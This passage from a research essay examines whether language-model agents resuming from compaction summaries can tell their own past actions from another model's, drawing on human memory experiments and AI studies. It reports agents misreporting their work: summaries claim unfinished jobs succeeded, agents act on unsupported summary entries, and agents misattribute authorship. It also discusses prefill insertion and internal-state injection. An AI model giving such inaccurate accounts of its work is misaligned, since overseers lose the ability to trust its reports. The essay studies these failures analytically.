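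Other researchers have since repeatedly replicated the effect and looked for its limits. *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?* found fewer false claims when the person in the video belonged to a different social group from the observer. *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance* (Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues, 2017) had 54 participants watch either the actor's movements or irrelevant objects in the background, and concluded that the effect requires attention to the action. Krackow, DeLarge and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of twins and friends. Twins were more likely to confuse whether they or their partner had been the subject of an *imagined* action, though both groups correctly recalled about the same number of actions they had performed.

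Psychologists often explain such mistakes with the theory of source monitoring, developed by Marcia Johnson and others. People infer where a memory came from, usually without noticing, from features such as how much visual detail it has and how much mental effort it seems to have involved. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail, and memories of imagined events more traces of the thinking that produced them. Both kinds of feature fade over time, which makes the memories easier to confuse. Memories of doing and memories of watching could become easier to confuse in the same way. *Observation inflation as source confusion* supports this explanation by finding that the confusion is symmetrical, so that people also mistake actions they performed for actions they observed.

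A rival explanation is that watching an action activates the observer's own motor system, so the memory resembles a memory of doing it. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* found no evidence for this. Giving people a movement task while they watched did not reduce their false claims.

Even if people work out the source of each memory, their memory judgments need not have an identification component. A woman who remembers shaking a bottle would not defend her judgment by saying that the memory is rich in sensations of movement and so probably comes from her own action, because she doesn't know that her brain uses such cues. By the test for grounds, the cues explain her judgment but are not among her reasons for it. Source monitoring does show that the process of settling who acted can go wrong even when the person draws no inference about it.

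Observation inflation is the closest case here to a real counterexample. It clearly meets the first condition. It meets the second if F is "shook the bottle", because the actor in the video did. But the test is about the first session, when nobody shook the bottle. If F is "shook the bottle in the first session", the participant is wrong about what happened as well as about who did it.

The third condition is harder to assess. Suppose a participant learns that she never shook the bottle. If her memory contains a picture of hands shaking it, she can still conclude that someone did. If the phrase "shake the bottle" only feels familiar, she has a hunch about her own past and no basis for a claim about anyone else. The standard test can't distinguish these possibilities. Kashihara and colleagues, for example, let participants answer only that, in the first session, they had performed an action,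 read about it or not encountered it.

A better test would tell participants that they had not performed a certain action, then ask whether anyone had, and include actions that nobody performed. Even then, a correct "someone did" might come partly from participants knowing that they had watched a video of someone performing actions.

If some participants did pass, they would have shown that memories of how an action *looked* can mislead people about who performed it. That shouldn't surprise anyone who accepts that observer memories are open to misidentification. Shoemaker's claim was about remembering an action from the inside. An experiment would threaten that claim only if a participant seemed to remember the weight of the bottle in her hand and, after the correction, could still tell from that apparent memory that somebody had shaken it. It's hard to see how she could, since she never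 had access to what the actor felt.

### Altered records of one's own past

All these people relied on what they seemed to remember. In other experiments, researchers give people an altered written record of their own past, which is the nearest human parallel to an agent reading a summary. Researchers have also run comparable tests on language models.

Barclay and Wellman (1986), in *Accuracies and Inaccuracies in Autobiographical Memories*, had a small group of adults write down everyday events for several months. They later showed each person a mixture of real entries and false ones and asked which were theirs. People recognized most of their own entries but also accepted many of the false ones, and more of them as time went by.

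An experimenter can make a false diary entry in two ways, which lead to different errors. The first is to take the diarist's own entry about a lunch and change what happened at it. If she accepts the altered entry, she is right that it concerns her but wrong about the lunch, which is an error of predication. The second is to insert an entry from a stranger's diary. If she accepts that one, she may know that somebody had this lunch and be wrong only in thinking that it was her. This is a standard case of misidentification and has the same structure as the mistake about the passenger list. It doesn't count against the immunity of memory, because her grounds include the entry.

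In *Memory Blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) showed people slides of a crime. In one experiment the participants then reported details of what they had seen, and in another they picked a suspect out of a lineup. The researchers later showed them altered versions of their own answers. Most people didn't notice the change. When the researchers tested them again, their memories had shifted toward the altered answers.

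*Self-delivered misinformation* reports a similar result. Its participants accepted manipulated answers about an event they had witnessed, explained why they had given those answers, and afterward remembered the event differently. Earlier research had found that misleading information has more effect when it comes from a source people trust, and these participants believed the false answers were their own. They also had to come up with reasons for the answers, and picturing the false details may have strengthened the false memory.

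*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* gives reasons to doubt that people miss the change only because they have forgotten what they said. In a field study it discusses, witnesses who had identified the right person were more likely to say at the end that they had noticed a switch. But the witnesses who objected on the spot had been no more accurate than those who noticed nothing. People also miss switches only minutes after making their choice. Perhaps they have no reason to doubt a form they remember filling in.

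Suppose a witness reports a blue jacket, and an experimenter changes "blue" to "green" on her form. After reading it, she judges "I reported a green jacket". She hasn't confused herself with another witness, because no witness reported a green jacket, and the experimenter who wrote "green" wasn't reporting anything seen. If the experimenter had given her another witness's honest report of a green jacket and told her it was hers, she would know that some witness had reported a green jacket and be wrong only about which one. So the same false belief may or may not involve misidentification, depending on where the false record came from, and she can't tell which by reading it.

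The change in her memory makes the error harder to undo. While she relies on the form, someone can correct her by showing that the form isn't hers, and she can still conclude that somebody wrote it. Once she seems to remember the green jacket for herself, she will cite her memory when challenged and may not mention the form at all. She is then like Sacks, who had forgotten the letter and had only the picture of the bomb.

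## How deployed agents' summaries are written and introduced

The witnesses who read altered copies of their own answers could still compare them with some memory of the crime. A language-model agent that resumes after compaction usually has little besides the summary. So it matters how the summary was written and how the harness introduces it to the model. Developers differ on both, and OpenAI changed its wording within four months.

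### From a full window to a summary

An agent has its past only as text even before compaction. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends the model the whole conversation again with every request, including the commands the model has issued and their results. Until the window fills up, this text is a word-for-word record. Compaction replaces it with a description, in five steps:

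1. The software counts the tokens in the history (a token is a word or part of a word) and finds that they have passed a threshold.
2. It sends the history to a model, along with a request for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software removes the old history from the context and puts the summary in its place.
5. The agent carries on from the shortened context.

Claude's default compaction threshold was 150,000 tokens in May 2026, according to *Compaction*, Anthropic's documentation for developers. Codex compacts when the history fills 90 percent of the context window, according to *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), an analysis of its source code from March. Users can also request a summary, but most compactions interrupt an agent at work. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington, tool use rather than a user's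 message triggered 82.5 percent of compactions in Codex and 67 percent in Claude.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommended a newer method in which the developer's application decides when to request a summary. The application can keep the last few messages word for word, and the agent can go on working while the model writes the summary.

### What the resuming model has left

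The model usually gets other text along with the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness reloads the project's standing instructions and the agent's saved notes from disk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It also re-reads up to five files the agent read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the model gets only its location.

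Other harnesses keep less. When Codex uses its own summarization prompt, it keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages but discards the model's own messages and the results of its commands. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from software to models from many companies. According to its *Claude Code* documentation from November 2026, LiteLLM keeps only the summary and the user's last question when it does the compacting itself. Both designs keep some of the user's messages word for word, but keep only descriptions of the agent's own actions.

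The effects of those actions also survive, but outside the context. If the agent deleted the old log files, it can look in the folder and see that they are gone. But an empty folder, like the empty dish of oranges, doesn't show who emptied it.

The original record often survives too, though the model doesn't see it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing agents, keeps every message and shortens only what the model receives, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. When a user reopens a compacted Claude Code session, Anthropic says, the harness loads the last summary and any messages it didn't cover, but not the messages it replaced. Giving agents access to the full record may not help them much. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods using four leading models on three sets of long tasks. No method, including one that saved the full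 earlier context to a file, consistently beat the default of having the agent summarize its own history. But the comparison measured task success, and an agent can finish a task even if it is wrong about who did the earlier part.

### "You" and "another language model"

A chat model receives its context as a series of messages, each labeled with a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, the user role for requests, and the assistant role for the model's own earlier output. The harness has to put the summary under one of these roles, and the role can suggest who wrote the summary as much as the wording does.

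In May 2026, Anthropic's default prompt for these summaries began "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above". The summary was meant to provide continuity "so you can continue to make progress" once the history was gone. AWS's *Compaction* included the same prompt for people using Claude through Amazon. The summary then goes back into the context as part of an assistant message, so both the prompt's wording and the message's label present the writer and the reader as the same. Anthropic's November overview mentions a default prompt that developers can replace but doesn't include its text, so the wording may have changed since May.

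Claude Code has its own prompts, which Anthropic doesn't document but users have extracted from the program. *Context Compaction* (badlogic, 2025) reproduces one from a users' forum, which includes an instruction to attend to the user's requests and "your previous actions". A longer one, in the unofficial *source dump of claude code* from the spring of 2026, includes an instruction to list all the errors "that you ran into, and how you fixed them". For the user, the same session continues after compaction. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic says that a full context window doesn't end the session, and a reopened session starts with a line reading "Conversation compacted".

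Codex, by contrast, at first had the model describe its own work as a third party's. The first version of its compaction command, which aibrahim-oai (2025) added at the end of July, described the model as "a summarization assistant" that was about to read a conversation between a user and "a coding-focused AI (Codex)". In mid-November aibrahim-oai (2025) replaced this prompt and added a standard introduction to the summary. By early December the new prompt read "Create a handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", and the introduction began "Another language model started to solve this problem".

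This introduction goes into the context as a user message, after the user's own recent messages. If the summary mentions that the old log files were deleted, the resuming model reads, in effect, that another model deleted them. But the same model wrote the summary, at Codex's request, from a history of its own work. Each call to a model could be counted as a separate run, but the introduction refers to another *model*. The description of the November change doesn't explain the wording. It does have a practical use, because Codex recognizes old summaries by checking whether a message starts with this introduction.

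Most people who use Codex with OpenAI's models probably never trigger that introduction. As of March 2026, Codex used it only with models from other providers. For its own models, OpenAI does the compacting on its servers and returns output that users can't read.

| Path | How the summary request describes the work | How the summary reaches the model | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service for developers, automatic compaction | A transcript "you" have written | In an assistant message | May 2026 |
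| Claude Code | "Your previous actions" | As part of a continued session | December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Codex with other providers' models | Work that "another LLM" will resume | In a user message crediting "another language model" | March 2026 |
| Codex with OpenAI's models | OpenAI handles the request on its servers | As an encrypted item | January to April 2026 |
| OpenCode, an open-source coding agent | "Our conversation above" | In an assistant message marked as a summary | December 2025 |
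| LiteLLM, when it does the compacting | Anthropic's default prompt | In the system message, as "Previous conversation summary" | November 2026 |

The summary itself may also leave unclear whose work it describes. Codex prompts the model for "key decisions made", which can lead to lines like "Deleted the old log files", with no subject. The sample summary in LiteLLM's documentation reads "We have implemented the argument parser and file reader", though in that setup the model writing the summary may have implemented neither.

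### When a different model writes the summary

According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, automatic compaction used the model the developer had requested to write the summary, with no option to choose a different one. A developer who wants another model can write their own summarizing code and insert the result as an ordinary message. The November overview also lists this option.

Several other products let a model other than the agent's own write the summary. Inspect uses the agent's own model by default, but the user can name another, and an example in its documentation uses a smaller OpenAI model. Coder offers a similar setting in its coding agent. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, had no automatic compaction in December 2025. To continue in a new conversation, the user stated the next goal, and a secondary model picked out the relevant information from the old conversation.

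LiteLLM always summarizes with a model that the operator has chosen for the purpose, and it doesn't compact the history if the operator hasn't chosen one. In its documentation, the sample configuration names one of Anthropic's Claude models as the summarizer, and the sample request goes to one of Google's Gemini models. The operator could also choose the same model to summarize and to answer requests.

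LiteLLM also gives the summarizer Anthropic's default prompt unless the developer supplies other instructions. If that is still the prompt Anthropic published in the spring, the summarizer reads "You have written a partial transcript" even though it wrote none of it. In Codex, by contrast, the model that did the work is told that another model did it. Neither prompt is reliable evidence of who wrote the summary, and an agent that relied on the wording alone could mistake another model's work for its own or its own work for another model's.

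The model that reads a summary can also differ from the one that wrote it. When a Codex user switches to a model whose context window is too small for the existing history, Codex has the previous model write the summary, because that model can still take in the whole history. The new model then continues from the summary. If the summary comes with the usual introduction, the words "another language model" are true in this case. Codex also adds a message about the switch, so the new model has some evidence that a different model came before it. How this affects immunity depends on whether the agent's judgment rests on such evidence.

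### Summaries that only the provider can read

Bolin describes how OpenAI moved away from readable summaries in Codex. In an early version, the user typed a command, the model wrote a summary, and the conversation continued from that text. By January 2026, Codex instead automatically called an OpenAI service that returned a list of items to replace the history. One of these items was encrypted and, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

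OpenAI's *Compaction* guide for developers, from April 2026, describes this item as opaque and not intended for people to interpret. The developer can't read it but sends it back with the next request. The new context may also include some of the original messages. Anthropic's automatic compaction returns its summary as ordinary text that the developer can read.

Because the item is encrypted, outsiders can't check whether it contains "I deleted the log files", attributes the action to another model or leaves the subject out. It isn't clear that the item contains sentences at all. "Latent understanding" might be a loose description of an ordinary summary, or it might mean some record of the model's internal state, which would make the comparison with a diary much less apt. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to code editors, allows for this by advising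 agents to omit the summary when they have no unencrypted version to show.

### An agent that took its summary for a briefing

William Waites built a compaction system in which a second agent, the compressor, monitors how much of the first agent's context window is full. When usage passes a set threshold, the compressor pauses the first agent, replaces its history with a summary the compressor has written, and lets the agent resume. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites 2026), a guest post on a mathematics blog, describes a test with the threshold set to zero, so that a single message triggered a compaction. According to the logs, the compressor reduced about 3,400 tokens to about 540.

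Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent correctly explained what compaction is and said that it hadn't happened yet. He asked whether there was a summary in its window, and it said yes and described the contents accurately. When he asked how the summary had got there, the agent answered that it was "provided to me by the system at the start of this conversation". It called the summary a briefing and, when he pressed it, denied that the summary was evidence of compaction.

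Waites then had the software add a line giving the agent the number of compactions that had taken place. With the same model and prompts, the agent now answered that it had been through one compaction cycle. He attributes the original mistake to compaction erasing the change the agent would have needed to remember, from a time without the summary to a time with it. He compares asking the agent about compaction to asking someone whether they experienced being asleep.

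The comparison is partly fair, but people who wake up in bed usually work out that they have slept. The agent drew the wrong conclusion even though the summary was labelled and it knew what compaction is. Its answer was partly right, because software outside the agent had put the summary there and a different agent had written it. LiteLLM puts the summary in the system message, which would make "the system gave me this" an even more natural thing to say.

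This was one conversation with one agent, under a threshold that nobody would use in practice. Waites asked the agent only about compaction, not whether it had done the things in the summary. An agent might get the origin of a summary wrong while still claiming the actions as its own. Controlled experiments on self-attribution test that more directly. For its corrected answer, the agent cited "the runtime context". It had learned about its own past by reading a statement about it, much as the woman with the passenger list did.

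### Commands that never finished

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (Tamba, 2026), a July paper about Claude Code, describes a more ordinary mistake. A long-running command prints some results but times out before saving anything. The summary then records the printed lines as confirmed results, and later sessions treat them as established. Tamba attributes this to confusing what appeared on the screen with what the program wrote to permanent storage.

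*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026), a guide for Codex users named after a paper, describes a case in which a summary recorded that two parts of a job had completed successfully, although the output file contained eleven error messages and no successful entries. The false claim passed from a session running Claude Opus 4.7 to a later one running Opus 4.6. The paper documents four such instances from a single 48-hour workflow and makes no claim about how common they are.

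If an agent relied on this summary and reported "I completed both parts", its mistake would be an error of predication, because nobody had completed them. Once corrected, the agent couldn't fall back on the claim that someone else had. The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 makes no difference here, because Opus 4.7 hadn't finished the job either.

The same kind of error turned up in a larger analysis of agents' failures. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent had been carrying out an entry in a summary. Earlier output from the agent's environment supported only 4 of those entries. It contradicted 3 and gave no support for the other 22. The runs came from only ten task scenarios, and because every run had failed, the analysis doesn't measure how often agents follow unsupported entries without harm.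 But after compaction, an agent can't tell which entries record what happened and which the summarizer inferred. Nous Research's agent, Hermes, introduces every summary with a warning to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions". The warning indicates how much authority to give the summary, but not who did the work it describes.

Misidentification would require a summary that is right about the work but misleading about who did it. This could easily happen in Claude Code, where the main agent can hand a large reading task to a subagent, which works in its own context window and sends back only a short report. Suppose a later compaction summary says "Read all the server logs and found the fault". The resuming agent might then report that it read the logs itself. If someone corrected it, it could still say, from the summary alone, that some agent had read them.

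## Experiments on whether language models can tell their own past from another's

An agent whose summary contains the line "Read all the server logs" could avoid mistaking a subagent's work for its own if it had some other way to tell who did the work. It might use the text's style, its position in the transcript, or an internal trace, meaning anything left in the model's processing from when it produced the text. Only an internal trace would be much like a memory. Researchers have studied all three clues, but the clues are hard to separate, and most of the experiments test whether a model can recognize its own words, not its own actions.

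### Recognizing one's own style

In an influential early study from 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that several models could recognize text they had written. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the researchers had models write summaries and then identify their own, and even Llama2-7b-chat, a small model, could do this without extra training. The summaries covered news articles, not anything the models had done.

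Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found much less of this ability in newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 2,000 texts between them, and each model then judged whether it had written each text. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time, because each model wrote a tenth of the texts. The models' average accuracy was 82.1 percent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on texts of about 500 words. When they had to choose the author from a list of all ten models, they did about as well as chance. GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of the texts as its own, and GPT-5 almost none.

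These results may conflict less than they seem to, because some tests are easier than others. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), the model sees a human's continuation of a passage next to its own and has to say which one it wrote. That is presumably easier than telling itself apart from nine other chatbots. *AwarenessBench* calls the task "amnesic authorship attribution", because the model relies on regularities in the text and doesn't recall writing it.

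Recognizing one's own text by its style is like recognizing one's handwriting on an unsigned page. Someone who says "I wrote this" because she recognizes the handwriting is relying partly on an identification, and she may be right that somebody wrote the page but wrong that it was her. Style is an even poorer guide for an agent. An agent can't use it to tell apart two runs of the same model, and the style of a summary is evidence only of who wrote the summary, who may not have done the work it describes.

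A model may also register that a text is its own without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how widely a model spreads probability across possible next tokens. Each of five models was more certain of the next token when it read its own answers than when it read another model's, even when the researchers had told all five to write as pirates. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in a version of Llama that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

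### Where the text stands in the transcript

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, put each of 150 texts in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, and asked 25 openly available models who had written it. Because the text was the same in each case, the models could not use style as a clue. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message. Only seven of the 25 models could make this distinction. When the message answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation, a partly different set of models succeeded.

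The researchers also found a "self-index" inside 13 of the models, including the seven that succeeded. This is a consistent difference in how a model represents text in its own role. They then edited it in six models. When they gave an assistant message the self-index of a user message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own. When they did the reverse, the models claimed the user's message more often, though in some the effect was small.

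The edits also affected a number-guessing game in which nobody asked about authorship. In one message, the writer claimed to have chosen the secret number. A model that treated the message as its own invited the user to guess, and a model that treated it as the user's started guessing. So the mark affects what the model does, as well as how it answers "Who wrote this?" It is rather like the cues in human source monitoring, which determine whose action someone remembers without being among that person's reasons.

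However, the text in the assistant message didn't have to come from the model. A model that relies on the self-index will attribute to itself whatever the harness puts in the assistant role. This could affect compaction, since Anthropic's service put the summary in an assistant message and Codex put it in a user message. But Li and colleagues asked who wrote a message, not who did the things it describes, and an agent could correctly say it didn't write a summary while still claiming the work described there as its own.

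The role labels also affect what models say about themselves in general. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the origin of first-person statements in Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of models whose developers have published intermediate versions. The standard denial of being conscious was almost absent from the text used in the first stage of training, but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used later. When Šekrst questioned the finished models without the chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is), most of the trained self-description disappeared. Removing the template made more difference than any rewording of the question.

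Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence of the state it reports only if the statement is about the machine that produces it and is connected to that state. For "I deleted the log files" to meet both conditions, "I" must refer to the agent that is speaking, and the agent must be saying this because of the deletion. But the study concerns what models say about their nature, not their past actions, and its largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about how today's leading agents report their work.

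Even with the labels in place, agents may lose track of who suggested what. *XYEval* (2026) gave coding agents misleading advice in the user's message and had another model collect the agents' statements about whose idea it was. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the share of first-person statements such as "I think" more than doubled. *XYEval* suggests that the agents may be taking the user's idea for their own, but someone who accepts bad advice can also say "I think" while remembering who gave it.

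### Text inserted into the model's own messages

If someone inserts text into an assistant message, its position wrongly suggests that the model wrote it, so the model has to rely on something else to notice the insertion. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model had answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then inserted a passage into the model's reply, often arguing for the option it didn't prefer, let it continue, and asked whether it had written the earlier text.

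Claude Opus 4.5 caught between 9 and 35 percent of the passages that went against its preferences, depending on where the researchers inserted them, and never denied writing text it had written. With more explicit prompting, it caught 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning. Style was a major clue, because Anthropic's models caught inserted reasoning much more often when the researchers had a different model reword it.

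Wang and colleagues also asked models whether long records of programming work were their own, and the answers were much less reliable. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 sometimes correctly denied writing GPT-5.2's messages, but it cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in them, which had nothing to do with writing style.

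Immunity doesn't rule out a model disowning its own run, which is only a failure to claim something that was its own. A model that claims another's run may well be misidentifying itself, because on learning that it didn't write the transcript, it can still see that something did. Models seldom raise the question of authorship themselves. In a further test on ordinary conversations, 14 models almost never remarked on a replaced message when asked simply to continue, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

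### An intention planted afterward

None of this shows that a model can consult a trace of what it meant to say. To test for one, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of Anthropic's models. The experiment has four steps:

1. The model reads a sentence, along with a request to say what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher forces its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread".
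3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the conversation, but adds a pattern of activity that represents bread while the model is processing the original sentence, before the forced word.

With the added pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted "bread" as intended and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding a different word's pattern didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right pattern after the forced word, when the model was reading the question about it. So the model seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by its internal activity before the word appeared. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly, and many older models showed it more weakly.

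Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model looks up a finished plan or partly works out afresh what it would have said, using whatever it can still access from the earlier processing.

Like Larry with his graft, the model sincerely makes a false claim about its own past because someone has tampered with the state it relies on. But Larry's memory comes from a visit that Earl really made, whereas the bread pattern comes from another occasion, when the model was about to talk about bread but nobody was answering this sentence. The model says it meant to give this answer, and it's hard to find anyone else who meant to, so its mistake is an error of predication, like a false memory of one's own life. The pattern also represents only a concept, while Larry seems to remember a whole scene.

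G. and Lindsey inserted text from one run of Llama-3.1-70B into another. When asked to "think of a food", this model tends to select one before it writes anything. They made its answer begin with "Haggis is", which it had written in a separate run when asked to describe haggis. The model then reported that the beginning of its answer wasn't its own. Across five topics, it gave this response a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99.

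The researchers then replaced the model's stored results from reading "think of a food" with those from the run about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. In all eight topics they tried, the opposite swap made the model disown answers it had freely written, at least at some settings.

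Here the misleading trace does come from a run that wrote those words unprompted. If two runs of one model count as two agents, this meets two of the conditions for real misidentification: the model wrongly takes the words for its own, and its trace derives from another agent that produced them. But the words are also in the model's context, so if it learned of its mistake, it could still tell from the text alone that something had written them. We would have to remove the text to find out what the trace alone supports.

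The same study gives a reason to treat style and internal trace as separate clues. The lower uncertainty a model shows when reading its own text depends partly on how surprising it finds each token. Transferring only the part of the stored results that tracks surprise and uncertainty didn't change the model's verdict on whether it had meant to write the text, but transferring everything else changed it completely. So a model's familiarity with a text and its judgment about whether it meant to write it can depend on different internal information.

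These traces exist only because the model has processed the earlier conversation. When a harness replaces that conversation with a readable summary, the model processes the summary instead and the traces of the original are gone. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item might preserve something like them.

### When two agents share a memory

*Mine or Yours?* (2026) is the closest experiment to Larry's case among those with two actual agents. Each agent is assigned its own priority to follow. The researchers link one agent's internal memory directly into the other's and ask the receiver about its assignment. Without the link, the receiver never claims its partner's assignment as its own. When the two memories have equal weight, it claims the partner's assignment in 49.3 percent of answers with a Qwen model and 49.1 percent with a Llama model. When the partner's memory has double weight, the figures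 rise to 95.8 and 85.1 percent.

The receiver makes this mistake even though its partner's memory contains the partner's name. The figures near 50 percent are what we would expect if the receiver had access to two assignments and couldn't tell which was its own. Larry's case is different because he has one memory of the Sagrada Familia and no competing memory of where he was that day. Still, some agent does have the assignment that the receiver claims, and the receiver is wrong about which agent that is. This mistake is therefore a better candidate for misidentification than Lindsey's planted words, though an assignment is a fact about the present and not something the agent remembers doing.

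The partner can also send a text message. If the message is unsigned, the Qwen model claims the partner's assignment in 14.6 percent of answers and the Llama model never does. Text therefore seems much safer than a direct link, but the two conditions differ in more than the medium. The message contains only a short reflection, not the whole memory, and it has its own place after the receiver's instructions. A compaction summary is also text, but it replaces the agent's own history, so an agent may be more likely to treat it as a record of itself.

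### Whether another copy counts as "me"

In the haggis experiment, it matters whether two runs of one model are two agents or one, and models don't have a fixed view on this. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told five openly available models about another deployment with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked them whether that deployment was them. They said yes in fewer than 1 percent of responses.

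The researchers then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what its "I" refers to. The definitions made a large difference to the answers:

| What the training identified "I" with | Responses that called the identical deployment "me" |
|---|---|
| The running process | 0% |
| The model family | 39% |
| The parameters | 70% |
| The objective | 80% |
| The preferences | 83% |

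The 39 percent is probably too low, because many of the negative answers described both deployments as parts of one self.

This complicates any test of self-attribution. Suppose an agent reads that another run of the same model deleted the log files, and it says "I deleted them". The agent has misidentified itself if its "I" refers to the running process, but the statement is true if "I" refers to the parameters. Salje found a similar uncertainty about whom Larry's "I" refers to. Hao and Ho asked about a copy that exists at the same time, not about past actions, so it isn't known whether the trained models would also claim a copy's past actions as their own. Still, their results suggest that researchers should ask "Did this run do it?" as well as "Did you do it?"

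### Taking over another model's work

Users often switch models in the middle of a task, so several studies test models that continue another model's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and replaced a weaker model with a stronger one partway through, or the reverse. The incoming model always started with the files as the outgoing model had left them. It was given either the full record of the earlier work, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself after reading the record, or no record. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

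| Outgoing and incoming model | Full record | Summary by outgoing model | Summary by incoming model | No record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 66.8 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Which model wrote the summary made little difference to success. The largest gap was about three points, and it didn't always favor the same writer. But both summaries describe work that the incoming model didn't do, so even the one it wrote isn't a self-written summary in the relevant sense. The harness also introduced both as an account of "a previous agent's work". When the incoming model received the full record instead, no message said that the model had changed. It would then have good reason to take the earlier steps for its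 own, but the study measured only success, cost and number of steps.

Another model's history can also change how a model works. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between the sessions of a long task, such as buying six compatible products. On its own, the small Qwen3.5-4B completed 12.9 percent of the later purchases correctly. Given the unedited history of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it completed 47.5 percent, and in one example it began to write more detailed search queries like the larger model's. Given summaries of that history instead, it completed only 10.7 percent.

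This influence persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same successes and failures. So a full record gives the next model examples to imitate as well as facts, and a summary removes many of those examples. The small model may have picked up habits from the record without thinking it had made the earlier purchases, just as people pick up habits from colleagues. In these experiments, Qwen3.5-27B wrote all the summaries passed on at a switch, and the harness labeled them as the previous assistant's work.

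Two other studies have similar limits. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) found that performance can rise or fall even when a new model takes over only the last turn of a conversation. It leaves summaries to future work. *Handoff Debt* (2026) had agents take over interrupted coding jobs, in some cases from another run of a Qwen model. Agents with a full record needed 57 to 59 percent fewer steps than agents with only the files, and agents with notes needed 20 to 46 percent fewer. These figures don't measure whose work the new agent took the earlier work to be.

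### What nobody has swapped

None of these studies swaps the summaries of two runs and then asks each agent what it did. The handoff studies pass summaries to agents that didn't do the work, but don't test what those agents claim. The studies that test models' claims use messages, inserted passages or linked memories. Panickssery's test used summaries of news articles, and Waites asked only where the summary came from.

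The simplest missing experiment would give three agents of the same model the same task. One would resume from a summary of its own run, one from a summary of another run of that model, and one from a summary of a different model's run. If all three summaries contained the line "Deleted the old log files", researchers could see whether the agents were equally likely to claim they had deleted the files. They could then repeat the test with the same summary in an assistant message and a user message, and with "you" or "another language model" in the introduction. To separate the effect of who wrote the summary from the effect of who did the work, they would also need a second model to summarize the agent's own run. None of the handoff studies compares such a summary with one the agent wrote itself.

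Counting false claims would still not show which kind of error the agents made. As with observation inflation in people, the researchers would have to tell an agent only that it hadn't deleted the files, then ask whether anything else had deleted them. If the summary stays in view, a correct answer shows what the text supports. To test whether an agent can draw on anything besides the text, they would have to give two agents the same summary, describing only one agent's own run, and see whether their answers differ.

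## Whether a self-written summary keeps the immunity of memory

Suppose an agent updating an online shop's software runs a database migration, a script that changes how the database is organized. It then runs the project's tests, and three fail. When its context window fills up, the harness has the same model summarize the work, and the summary includes the line "I ran the database migration; three tests fail". After compaction, the agent reads this line, judges "I ran the migration", and starts on the failing tests.

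The judgment is true. But could an agent with these grounds be right that something ran the migration and wrong only in thinking that it did so itself? The philosophers of memory discussed so far were not writing about compaction summaries, so answering this means applying their tests to a new case. The tests don't require the agent to have experiences, since "judging" can simply mean producing the statement and relying on it in later steps.

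### Falling back on "something ran it"

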